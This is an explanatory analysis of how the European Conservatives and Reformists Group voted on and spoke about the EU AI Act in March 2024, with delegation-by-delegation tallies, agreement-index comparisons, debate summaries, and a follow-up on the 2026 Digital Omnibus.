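# How the European Conservatives and Reformists voted on the final EU AI Act in March 2024, and what they said about it

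## What was Parliament voting on, and what had the ECR Group asked for?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then had to agree on one text. The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for AI systems in uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring or policing. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. In the plenary vote of 13 March 2024, 523 members voted in favour, 46 voted against and 49 abstained, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

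The European Conservatives and Reformists (the ECR Group), which brings together national conservative and right-wing parties, did not vote as a bloc. The group had 68 members in March 2024, of whom 59 voted and 9 did not, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page, which compiles Parliament's official voting records. Its largest party was Poland's Law and Justice. Others included Brothers of Italy, Spain's Vox, the Czech Civic Democrats and the Sweden Democrats. The group's members from each country form a national delegation, which can include more than one party. Some of these parties also helped shape the law through the Council. Brothers of Italy and the Civic Democrats led their countries' governments during the negotiations, and Law and Justice led Poland's until December 2023.

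The bill was shared by the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection and the Committee on Civil Liberties. Their rapporteurs, the members who led the work on the text, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Political groups without the lead role appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow a bill and negotiate on their behalf. The ECR Group's were Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member from Law and Justice, in the Internal Market Committee, and Rob Rooken, a Dutch member, in the Civil Liberties Committee.

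### From the committees to the plenary

The two committees adopted their version on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Parliament published each member's vote by name, and the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) show that the ECR Group was already divided. Złotowski, Rooken and Jadwiga Wiśniewska of Poland voted for, Eugen Jurzyca of Slovakia voted against, and Vincenzo Sofo of Italy abstained. A common measure of such splits is the agreement index, which runs from 1, when all of a group's voters choose the same option, to 0, when they divide evenly between for, against and abstention. The index is the share of the largest camp minus half the share of everyone else, which for the five ECR members gives 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4. Five people are a small sample, but both of the members who had negotiated the text supported it.

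The full Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The vote set Parliament's negotiating position for the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle one text. The first session began that evening. On 8 December 2023, negotiators reached a provisional agreement, which Parliament and Council each still had to approve. The last round lasted more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The two committees approved the agreement on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, and sent it to the plenary.

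By then Parliament had little room to change the text. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) resolution notes that the Council's representative had promised, in a letter of 2 February, to approve Parliament's position. That promise depended on the agreed text, so any change would have put the deal at risk.

In March, members therefore voted only once, on amendment 808, which contained the whole provisional agreement. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) page lists 28 separate votes in June 2023 on amendments and passages before the vote on the whole text, including ten on Article 5, which lists the banned practices. That allowed a member to oppose one ban, support another and still back the law. In March, a member who liked the help for small firms but objected to police use of facial recognition had to weigh the two and cast a single vote, so how members voted, including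 by abstaining, is not direct evidence of what they thought about any rule in the Act. The evidence for their reasons is what they said in debate or in an explanation of vote, a short spoken or written statement that a member may add to the record.

### What the group wanted in 2023

The ECR Group said what it wanted in two press releases. The first, *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, came out after the committee vote in May. In it, Złotowski welcomed the inclusion of two ECR proposals. One was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which firms can develop and test AI before putting it on the market. The other was measures to help small and medium-sized firms use the technology. He linked both to productivity, which he said Europe would have to raise if it was serious about a shorter working week. He also expected that lawmakers would need to review and update the law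 as the technology developed. Rooken spoke mainly about fundamental rights and thought people were "probably underestimating" how large AI's effects would be.

After the June vote, the group issued a second release, titled *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*. It said the text met several of the group's demands: incentives for AI research, support for small technology firms, a stronger role for sandboxes, and transparency obligations in high-risk areas. Złotowski was slightly more reserved than the headline, calling the text a good starting point "for further amendments", especially on innovation. Rooken asked the Council to share Parliament's concern about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, either live ("real-time") or from recordings. He said Europe should "not allow the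 use of facial recognition in public spaces".

The group's own list of demands includes sandboxes, research and small firms, but not the ban on facial recognition. The ban appears only in a statement by Rooken, one of the group's two negotiators, so it is safest to treat it as Rooken's position, although the group published it under its name. Neither release mentions general-purpose AI.

Six ECR members spoke in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023 and two more contributed in writing, according to the verbatim record, European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Złotowski, who spoke for the group, compared AI to a medicine with side effects. He said the ECR Group had cared most about balancing new administrative duties for companies, especially small European technology firms, with proper protection for consumers and citizens. He wanted the rules as soon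 as possible. Adam Bielan, also from Poland, named two improvements the group had pushed for: consistency with existing EU law on data protection and online platforms, and sandboxes in every member state.

Rooken told the chamber that he usually opposed EU legislation but supported this bill. He went further than in the press release, rejecting retrospective as well as live biometric identification in public spaces. He argued that governments would first make exceptions for terrorists, missing children and serious crime, then for other suspects, until step by step everyone was under surveillance.

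Others in the group had different worries. Elżbieta Kruk of Poland cited the open letter in which hundreds of researchers and industry figures had warned of profound risks to humanity. She called the new rules badly needed and praised their limits on biometric identification. Beata Mazurek, a party colleague, wanted a framework that would protect citizens without holding back Polish firms. Carlo Fidanza of Brothers of Italy conceded that the EU had perhaps gone too far too soon. He still supported having a law, but asked that lawmakers keep room to adapt it so that Europe would not fall behind its global rivals. Karol Karski of Poland wrote that Parliament had found the right balance between safety and burdens on business.

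Jurzyca, who had voted against the Act in committee, was the only clear critic. He said Britain's approach to AI regulation cost a tenth as much as the EU's, and that the EU's rules were less flexible and too detailed. As an example, he cited the requirement that firms look after their employees' AI literacy.

During the debate, no ECR speaker asked for police exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, though speakers from the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, repeatedly called for them. This is weak evidence that the ECR Group agreed with Rooken, since most of its speakers did not mention the subject.

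### General-purpose AI models

Parliament's June position would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to assess and mitigate potential risks and enter the model in an EU database before offering it on the European market, Agence Europe reported. Companies whose models generate text or images would also have had to mark the output as artificial and publish detailed summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

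In December the negotiators replaced this with two tiers of duties, set out in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release on the deal. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to do harm on a large scale, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, and test it adversarially by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must report serious incidents to the Commission, keep the model secure against attack and report on its energy efficiency. Until official technical standards exist, they may rely on codes of practice to show compliance.

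A model's tier depends mainly on how much computation went into training it. The European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the upper tier, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The threshold is a proxy for what a model can do and gives little indication of how people will use it. Because it will become outdated as hardware and methods improve, the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a secondary rule that needs no new law.

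The deal limited the duty to assess and mitigate risk to providers of the most powerful models, instead of all providers, and set a numerical threshold that Parliament's June text had not contained. It also widened the training summary to cover all training content, not just copyrighted material. A small company training a modest model had lighter obligations than Parliament had proposed in June. That fits the balance Złotowski had asked for for small firms, although he had not asked for it in connection with these models.

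### Biometric identification in public spaces

The deal went against Rooken on this point. In June Parliament had voted to ban all real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. According to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023), it allowed identification from recordings only for prosecuting serious crimes, and only with a judge's authorisation. The EPP had tabled amendments to let police use live identification to prevent terrorist attacks, find missing people and track down suspects in serious crimes. Parliament rejected them all, according to Agence Europe.

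Six months later much the same three exceptions were in the agreed text. Police may not use real-time identification in public spaces as a rule, but they may use it for:

- targeted searches for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- the prevention of a specific and present terrorist threat;
- locating or identifying a person suspected of one of a list of crimes, among them terrorism, murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime.

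Each use must be limited in time and place, and the police need authorisation beforehand. Parliament's press service described this in December as judicial authorisation, but by March Parliament's wording was "judicial or administrative". The Act does accept an independent administrative authority in place of a court. In an urgent case, officers may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. Each member state decides whether to give its police these powers, which it must do through national law.

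The final text also loosened the rules on identifying people from recordings. Parliament had wanted to ban this, with an exception. The final text instead classes it as a high-risk use, which is lawful if the police meet requirements that include authorisation and a link to a criminal offence. The ban on live identification now covers only law enforcement, whereas the June version had applied to anyone. Parliament did keep its ban on indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. That limits how the police and their suppliers can build facial recognition systems, but it is far from a ban on using them in public spaces.

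### Research, sandboxes and small firms

The final text stayed close to Parliament's June position on Złotowski's subjects and in places went beyond it. Parliament had already voted to exempt research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, provided the work respects fundamental rights and EU law. The Act keeps a similar exemption and adds another for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption for development work does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out a product on the public is still subject to the Act.

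The trilogue deal also kept sandboxes. National authorities must set them up and give small firms and start-ups priority access, generally free of charge. A small company can then learn from the regulator what the law requires before paying to finish a product. The deal added a framework for testing high-risk systems in the real world outside a sandbox, under safeguards, and small firms may submit simplified technical documentation for such systems.

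Small firms also face lower maximum fines. For using banned AI practices, the most serious breach, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000.

The final Act did drop one protection for small firms, an article in Parliament's June text against unfair contract terms that a larger company imposes on a small firm or start-up when supplying tools or components for a high-risk system. The Act instead provides for voluntary model contract terms, which the Commission's AI Office may draw up.

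## How did each national delegation vote?

Of the ECR Group's 38 votes for the AI Act, 22 came from Poland and eight from Italy. Only one of the 31 Polish and Italian members who took part did not vote for it. Among the group's other 28 voters, who came from 13 countries, eight voted for the act, eight voted against it and 12 abstained.

The roll-call published with the European Parliament's minutes lists members by surname and political group. The table adds their countries and parties. The roll-call omits members who did not vote. Partei des Fortschritts' *Conservation, management and control measures* (2024), a German party's page on a fisheries vote four weeks after the AI Act vote, lists all 68 members of the group, nine of whom do not appear in the AI Act roll-call.

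| Country | Party | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Law and Justice, with allies from its list | 22 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Italy | Brothers of Italy | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Netherlands | JA21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | Reformed Political Party (SGP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | More Direct Democracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | Stood for Forum for Democracy, later independent | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
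| Spain | Vox | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Czechia | Civic Democrats | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Belgium | New Flemish Alliance | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sweden | Sweden Democrats | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | Stood for the Sweden Democrats, later independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulgaria | VMRO | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finland | Finns Party | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Croatia | Croatian Conservative Party | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| France | Reconquête | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
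| Germany | Bündnis Deutschland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greece | Greek Solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latvia | National Alliance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lithuania | Electoral Action of Poles in Lithuania | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Romania | Stood for the Social Democrats, later left them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slovakia | Freedom and Solidarity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **38** | **8** | **13** | **9** |

Country totals compiled by HowTheyVote.eu, which cover all political groups, offer a check on the matching of names to countries. In Poland, Spain, Belgium, Czechia and France, every abstention came from the ECR. Poland's only abstention was Patryk Jaki's, and Spain's four came from the Vox members Mazaly Aguilar, Jorge Buxadé Villalba, Margarita de la Pisa Carrión and Hermann Tertsch. Belgium had three abstentions, Czechia four and France one. Italy's seven abstentions all came from outside the ECR.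 Neither Poland nor Italy cast any votes against.

Dorien Rookmaker of the Netherlands was the only ECR member to correct her vote. The roll-call lists her in favour, but she later told Parliament that she had meant to vote against. Such corrections go into the minutes but do not change the result. Counting hers would make the group's split 37 for, 9 against and 13 abstaining.

The nine who did not vote were Ryszard Czarnecki, Karol Karski, Elżbieta Kruk and Tomasz Poręba of Poland, Carlo Fidanza and Raffaele Stancanelli of Italy, Teuvo Hakkarainen of Finland, Waldemar Tomaszewski of Lithuania and Roberts Zīle of Latvia. All nine also missed the previous vote, on the European Media Freedom Act, which suggests that most were away from the chamber. Kruk was back for the next item, on consumer disputes. Six of the nine belonged to the Polish and Italian delegations, which were nearly unanimous,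 so full attendance would probably have added a few votes in favour.

### Who voted against, and who abstained

The eight votes against came from five countries:

- Michiel Hoogeveen, Rob Rooken and Rob Roos of the Netherlands;
- Johan Nissinen and Charlie Weimers of Sweden;
- Ladislav Ilčić of Croatia;
- Eugen Jurzyca of Slovakia;
- Cristian Terheş of Romania.

The group's two negotiators, Kosma Złotowski and Rooken, had both supported Parliament's version in committee ten months earlier, but Złotowski voted for the final Act and Rooken voted against it. Jurzyca opposed both versions. Vincenzo Sofo of Italy, who had abstained in committee, joined the rest of Brothers of Italy in voting for the Act. Of the five ECR members who voted in committee, only Rooken and Sofo had changed their position by March.

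The Dutch delegation split, with Bert-Jan Ruissen of the SGP, a conservative Protestant party, and Rookmaker recorded as voting for the Act and the other three against. If Rookmaker's correction is counted, Ruissen was the only Dutch member of the group to back it. All the Dutch seats except Ruissen's were won on the list of Forum for Democracy, a nationalist party. Three of their holders had since left that party, and the fourth, Hoogeveen, had replaced someone who had left. In Sweden, Peter Lundgren, who had led the Sweden Democrats' list in 2019, voted for the Act, while Nissinen and Weimers voted against.

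All the members from Vox, the Civic Democrats and the New Flemish Alliance (a Flemish nationalist party) abstained, accounting for eleven of the thirteen abstentions. The other two were by Jaki, from a smaller party allied with Law and Justice, and Nicolas Bay, the group's only French member.

The delegations also did not split by whether their party was in government at home. Brothers of Italy voted for the Act and the Civic Democrats abstained, though each led a national government in March 2024. Law and Justice had lost power three months earlier, and nearly all of its members voted for the Act.

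### How divided was the group compared with others?

On the agreement index, the ECR's largest camp was the 38 members in favour and the rest numbered 21, which gives (38 − 10.5) / 59, or 0.47. The figures for every group, calculated from HowTheyVote.eu's totals, are:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |
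| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 | 0.66 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 0.59 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 | 0.47 |

The ECR was the least united of the seven groups. It was also well below Parliament as a whole, which scores 0.77 on the same formula, so members of the group agreed with each other less than members of the chamber in general did. (The 36 non-attached members who voted score lower still, at 0.33, but they are not a group and have no common line to keep.)

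One objection to the index is that it treats an abstention as no closer to a vote in favour than a vote against is. The older Rice index leaves out abstentions and divides the gap between votes for and against by their sum. On that measure Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, rises to 0.95, because only one of its members voted against. The ECR still comes last at 0.65, but The Left is so close at 0.68 that the order of the bottom two is not very meaningful.

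Identity and Democracy was divided largely because of Alternative for Germany (AfD), which cast nine of the group's eleven abstentions. One of the nine abstainers, Anderson (2024), told voters in *AI* that she and her party colleagues had "felt compelled to abstain" because the subject was so complex and because governments, as well as criminals and companies, could misuse the technology. Without the AfD, the group would have voted 41 for, 1 against and 2 abstaining. No single party accounts for the ECR's split in this way. Removing all four Vox members, for instance, raises the index only to 0.54.

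ECR members disagreed mostly between delegations rather than within them. Eight countries had more than one ECR member voting, and in five of them (Italy, Spain, Czechia, Belgium and Bulgaria) every member voted the same way. Poland had one dissenter, and only the small Dutch and Swedish delegations were substantially divided. Among the 28 voters from outside Poland and Italy, the agreement index falls to 0.14, close to an even three-way split. The large Polish delegation raises the group's overall score considerably.

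### Did the ECR's votes matter to the result?

The ECR's votes did not change the outcome. At this stage of the procedure, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count towards either side. Without the ECR, the Act would have passed by 485 votes to 38. If all 68 ECR members had voted against it, it would have passed by 485 to 106. If every member of Identity and Democracy had also voted against it, it would have passed by 444 to 164.

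ECR members made up just under 10% of those voting but cast 17% of the votes against and 27% of the abstentions. The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against and the Greens cast six, so most of the opposition to the Act did not come from the right. Four of the six Green votes came from members of Pirate parties, which campaign on digital rights.

The committee had approved the deal by a wide margin a month earlier, so members had good reason to expect it to pass. Someone who disliked one part of the Act could vote against it or abstain without putting the rest at risk. The votes alone therefore don't show whether the eight opponents would have been willing to see the law fail, or whether the thirteen who abstained had a preference.

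### The Media Freedom Act on the same day

Immediately before the AI Act, Parliament voted on the European Media Freedom Act. That law aims to protect journalists from political interference, enshrines editorial independence and seeks more openness about media ownership, according to Zawya's *European Parliament adopts EU media freedom law* (2024). It passed by 464 votes to 92, with 65 abstentions. The vote is a useful comparison because it took place on the same day and, like the AI Act vote, was on a provisional agreement with the Council contained in a single amendment.

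HowTheyVote.eu's *European Media Freedom Act* shows that 9 ECR members voted for, 34 voted against and 16 abstained, giving the group an agreement index of 0.36. The ECR was again the least united group. Agence Europe's *MEPs endorse political agreement with EU Council on Media Freedom Act* reported that the ECR and the far right had voted against the text or abstained. That describes most of the ECR but omits the nine members who supported the text.

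The same 59 ECR members took part in both votes, so it is possible to follow each of them from one law to the other:

| Vote on the AI Act | For the Media Freedom Act | Against it | Abstained on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 4 | 23 | 11 | 38 |
| Against | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Abstained | 4 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| **Total** | **9** | **34** | **16** | **59** |

Only ten of the 59 members voted the same way on both acts. The most common combination, chosen by 23 members, was to oppose the Media Freedom Act and then back the AI Act. These were Ruissen and all 22 Polish members who voted for the AI Act. Jaki also opposed the media law, bringing the Polish ECR votes against it to 23. HowTheyVote.eu counts 23 Polish votes against it across all groups, so no Polish member of any other group opposed it. The eight Italians abstained on the media law and supported the AI Act.

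The Polish members backed the AI Act but opposed the Media Freedom Act, so they were neither rejecting all new EU regulation nor approving whatever Parliament's negotiators had agreed with the Council. The roll-call does not record why they supported the AI Act. The Media Freedom Act concerns relations between the state and the press, and a member could object to any EU legislation on that subject without objecting to EU rules for AI products. Their opposition to the Media Freedom Act therefore does not show how strongly they supported the AI Act.

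The New Flemish Alliance's three members did nearly the reverse of Law and Justice, voting for the media law and abstaining on the AI Act. Their abstention was therefore not part of a general reluctance to support EU regulation that day. Vox opposed the media law but only abstained on the AI Act. The Civic Democrats all abstained on the AI Act but split on the media law. Veronika Vrecionová voted for it, Jan Zahradil voted against it, and Alexandr Vondra and Evžen Tošenovský abstained.

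Four members voted against both laws: Hoogeveen, Rooken, Roos and Terheş. Rooken had told Parliament in 2023 that he usually opposed EU legislation, but he, Roos and Terheş did not reject all of it. They voted for the next item on the agenda, a revision of the EU's rules on settling consumer disputes out of court, which Parliament adopted with 605 votes in favour.

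## What did ECR members say about the deal and the final rules?

The ECR Group published a press release after each of the two votes of 2023, but none has been found on the December deal or the final vote in March 2024. The group may still have issued one, though other groups' reactions are easy to find. The EPP Group published *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023) at 23:41 on 8 December, the night of the deal. Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), a collection of reactions published the next morning, includes one from Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for the liberal Renew Europe group.

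There is a similar gap for the final vote. Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* quotes the Socialists, Renew Europe, The Left and a member of the AfD, but nobody from the ECR. Searches in Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish found no statement by an ECR party either. The searches did not cover Polish or Czech, which matters because Polish members cast more than half of the group's votes for the Act and all four of its Czech members abstained. ECR members may also have given their reasons in the explanations of vote that the European Parliament's index to the bill lists for 13 March 2024.

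The main evidence of what ECR members said about the final rules is the plenary debate of 12 March 2024, the day before the vote. Two ECR members spoke, Kosma Złotowski and Vincenzo Sofo, compared with six in June 2023. Both voted for the Act. None of the 21 ECR members who voted against it or abstained spoke, so the debate includes only the views of ECR members who supported the Act.

### The speeches of 12 March 2024

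Złotowski again spoke for the group. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, he said that AI carried risks lawmakers could not ignore. He said Europe needed clear criteria for judging the safety of products and services that use AI, and a list of banned uses, above all for public institutions.

He then gave four examples of ECR priorities that had made it into the text:

- an exemption for the research and development phase;
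- fewer requirements and burdens for small and medium-sized firms;
- a stronger role for regulatory sandboxes;
- real guarantees for civil rights and privacy.

He said the success of the rules would now depend on the competence and commitment of the member states and of the bodies applying them. He said Europe also had to educate, invest and innovate, not only regulate, and ended by hoping that the AI Act would not hinder this.

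Three of the four priorities match the list the group had published in June 2023. The other was civil rights and privacy, where the earlier list had transparency obligations in high-risk areas. Złotowski did not say how the group would vote or mention that its members disagreed. His speech is good evidence of what the group's lead negotiator thought it had gained, but much weaker evidence of what Vox or the Civic Democrats thought, since all their members abstained the next day.

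Sofo, a member of Brothers of Italy, called the Act a first step towards bringing order and ethics to a sector in which large multinationals had so far trampled on fundamental rights. He said bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in the workplace were essential. Without them, he argued, Europe could become a "Big Brother" surveillance society, contrary to the principle of freedom.

Sofo spent the second half of his speech on what he called the "ideologisation" of algorithms. Google was then facing heavy criticism over its image generator, which he said was so full of politically correct and "woke" algorithms that it would not even produce portraits of white men. He saw this as one example of many, and said that AI was not a neutral tool and that whoever controlled it could use it to manipulate people's consciences and bring them into line with a dominant ideology.

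Sofo had abstained in committee in May 2023 and did not explain why he now supported the law. The two bans he praised cannot be the whole reason, because the committee's text already contained both.

### General-purpose AI models

Neither speaker discussed the duties that the December deal placed on providers of general-purpose models, although other speakers did. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Act, told the chamber that Parliament had initiated these rules, and thanked the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs for doing so. Złotowski was one of those shadow rapporteurs, but he did not list the rules among the ECR's successes.

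Neither Złotowski nor Sofo joined the disagreement over the two tiers. Breton defended the tiers as a way to control systemic risks without overburdening developers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators, but the Act requires it only for the largest. An ECR member could have supported Breton out of concern about costs, or van Sparrentak out of concern about the power of large technology companies.

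Sofo complained about the pictures a generative AI product produced, but the duties in the deal set no standard of political neutrality for a model's output. A provider of a very powerful model must assess systemic risks, and someone could argue that large-scale ideological bias is one of them. Sofo did not make that argument or propose any rule that would have prevented the problem.

Jean-Lin Lacapelle of France, speaking for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, came closer to linking this concern to the legislation. He welcomed the rejection of what he called a left-wing proposal to require AI systems to promote diversity.

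### Biometric identification

Złotowski and Sofo also said nothing about the exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public spaces. Złotowski called for a list of banned uses, especially by public institutions, which could include the police, but he didn't name any specific use. When Sofo warned about a surveillance society, he was referring to social scoring and emotion recognition at work.

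The exceptions were one of the main subjects of the debate. Hahn said Parliament had been unable to get the member states to accept a ban on real-time biometric surveillance, though it had secured important legal hurdles. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member who spoke for The Left, rejected the text because it allowed biometric tracking. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan member who belonged to no group, thought the exceptions could lead to authoritarianism, and cited Spain's use of the spyware Pegasus against Catalans. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member in the Green group, objected that police looking for one person would scan everyone.

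Lacapelle took the opposite view and claimed some of the credit for his group. He was pleased that police could use AI to look for abducted people, investigate possible Islamist attacks and combat child sexual abuse material. No ECR member joined this argument, in which speakers on the right defended police use of AI and most of its critics were on the left.

This is a marked change from June 2023, when Rob Rooken, the group's other negotiator, told the chamber that neither live nor retrospective identification had a place in public spaces. He did not speak in March 2024, and no later comment by him on the police exceptions has been found. *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on the independent parliamentary tracking site Parltrack, lists 27 amendments and the 2023 speech. The lack of a 2024 entry is weak evidence that he said nothing that year, because Parltrack omits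 speeches that other members are known to have made in the March debate.

Rooken voted for the version with the ban in 2023 and later against the version with the exceptions, so the loss of the ban is an obvious possible reason for the change. This is still a guess, because he said he usually opposed EU legislation, and his support in 2023 may be harder to explain than his later opposition.

Whether Złotowski's claim about "real guarantees" for civil rights and privacy is fair depends on what the final rules are compared with. Hahn thought Parliament had improved on the Commission's original proposal. But the guarantees were weaker than those in Parliament's own position of June 2023, and Złotowski did not tell the chamber this.

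### Burdens on business

Złotowski's claims about business are easier to check against the text, which does contain the research exemption, the sandboxes and the concessions to small firms.

These measures make compliance cheaper for small firms but leave most of the substance of the rules in place. A ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet the same basic standards for data quality, human oversight and accuracy as a multinational selling a similar product. Złotowski was right that small firms would have lighter burdens, but his claim that they would face fewer requirements is true mainly of paperwork.

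It is also hard to tell how much of this was due to the ECR. Two social democrats, Rovana Plumb of Romania and Josianne Cutajar of Malta, praised the same priority access to sandboxes and effort to reduce compliance costs. The Commission's 2021 proposal already included sandboxes and gave small providers priority. Złotowski claimed only that the final text included the ECR's priorities, which is correct, but several other groups could have said the same about their own.

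Rob Roos of the Netherlands, who had followed the bill for the ECR in the Industry Committee, voted against the final Act even though it largely met his request for a research exemption. Parltrack's *Activities of Robert ROOS related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes his proposal for a new recital, a passage in a law's preamble that helps explain its purpose. The recital would have stated that the Act "shall not restrict research and development activities", provided that researchers followed recognised ethical standards.

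Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP who spoke for the Legal Affairs Committee, was more openly doubtful than Złotowski. He called the law complex and complicated, and said it would suit a leading AI nation, which Europe was not. He feared that protecting everything and everyone would deprive the EU of some of the value that innovation creates, and he did not want the EU to become the world's parking-ticket office.

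Voss then said that the Commission's new AI Office should clarify unclear wording and issue guidelines as soon as possible, and that someone had to find and reduce the overlaps with other EU laws. He said companies needed a single interpretation for the whole EU, sandboxes for particular industries and access to good training data, including personal data. He wanted changes so that access to personal data would fit EU data protection law. He also said small and medium-sized firms would need "extreme" help to meet the requirements.

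Hahn welcomed the sandboxes and the clear division of responsibility between the companies that build a system and those that use it. But she said that red tape and ambiguities remained, and that large technology companies would cope with them more easily than small firms. She added that the Act must not hold back innovation, and asked the Commission to clarify the rules as it put them into practice.

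Złotowski hoped the Act would not hold back innovation, a concern close to Hahn's warning, and like Voss and Hahn he thought that much depended on how authorities applied the law. But he presented relief for small firms as an ECR achievement, while Voss and Hahn treated small firms as the ones most likely to struggle. The Act's lower fines and simpler forms do not resolve Hahn's objection, because a small firm must still work out what an ambiguous rule means and may have no lawyer to do it.

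### The liability directive and the Digital Omnibus

In 2025, Złotowski opposed another AI law, the AI liability directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022 and which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. The Internal Market Committee kept examining the proposal after the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw it. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* reports that Złotowski was responsible for drafting the committee's opinion, even though he strongly opposed keeping the proposal. The Commission withdrew the proposal later that year.

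Złotowski's opposition to the directive in 2025 fits what he had said before. He had said that Europe could not just regulate, and he had not called for legislation on civil liability, whereas Cutajar said in March 2024 that Parliament would need to pass it in its next term. His opposition does not show that he had turned against the AI Act, because the Act sets conditions that companies must meet to prevent harm, while the directive dealt with claims after harm had occurred.

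Others have since opposed liability rules while defending the Act. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in a plenary debate that October. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a better test because it amended the Act itself. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems so that technical standards would be ready before companies had to comply. It also banned "nudifier" apps, which create realistic nude images of people without their consent. The ECR Group supported the bill at first but abstained on the final text.

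The first vote took place in the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees. In the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, Piotr Müller of Poland, the group's new negotiator in the Internal Market Committee, called the text a partial step forward. He wanted Parliament to remove obligations that companies could not meet in practice, set realistic deadlines and leave more room for research and business use. He also regretted the defeat of an ECR amendment that would have made the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers, the companies behind many general-purpose models.

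In March 2026 the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The ECR Group said in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, a release apparently issued after that vote, that it had backed the compromise "with clear reservations". Müller complained that administrative burden, legal complexity and the effect on smaller businesses remained unresolved. The group accused the EPP and Renew Europe of talking about cutting regulation but voting against proposals to do so.

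Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The ECR then tabled amendments. Pisonero Hernàndez describes two of them in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. One would have specified that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market. The other would have tied the high-risk label to a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted on them, because a majority supported the agreed text.

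The first amendment is hard to reconcile with Złotowski's 2024 speech, in which he counted the research exemption as a success. Either the group now considered the exemption too unclear, or it wanted to extend it, perhaps to testing in real-world conditions. In both cases it was asking for more than Złotowski had been satisfied with two years earlier.

On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 13 ECR members in favour, none against, 62 abstaining and 6 not voting. The group was considerably more united than it had been on the AI Act, with an agreement index of 0.74 compared with 0.47.

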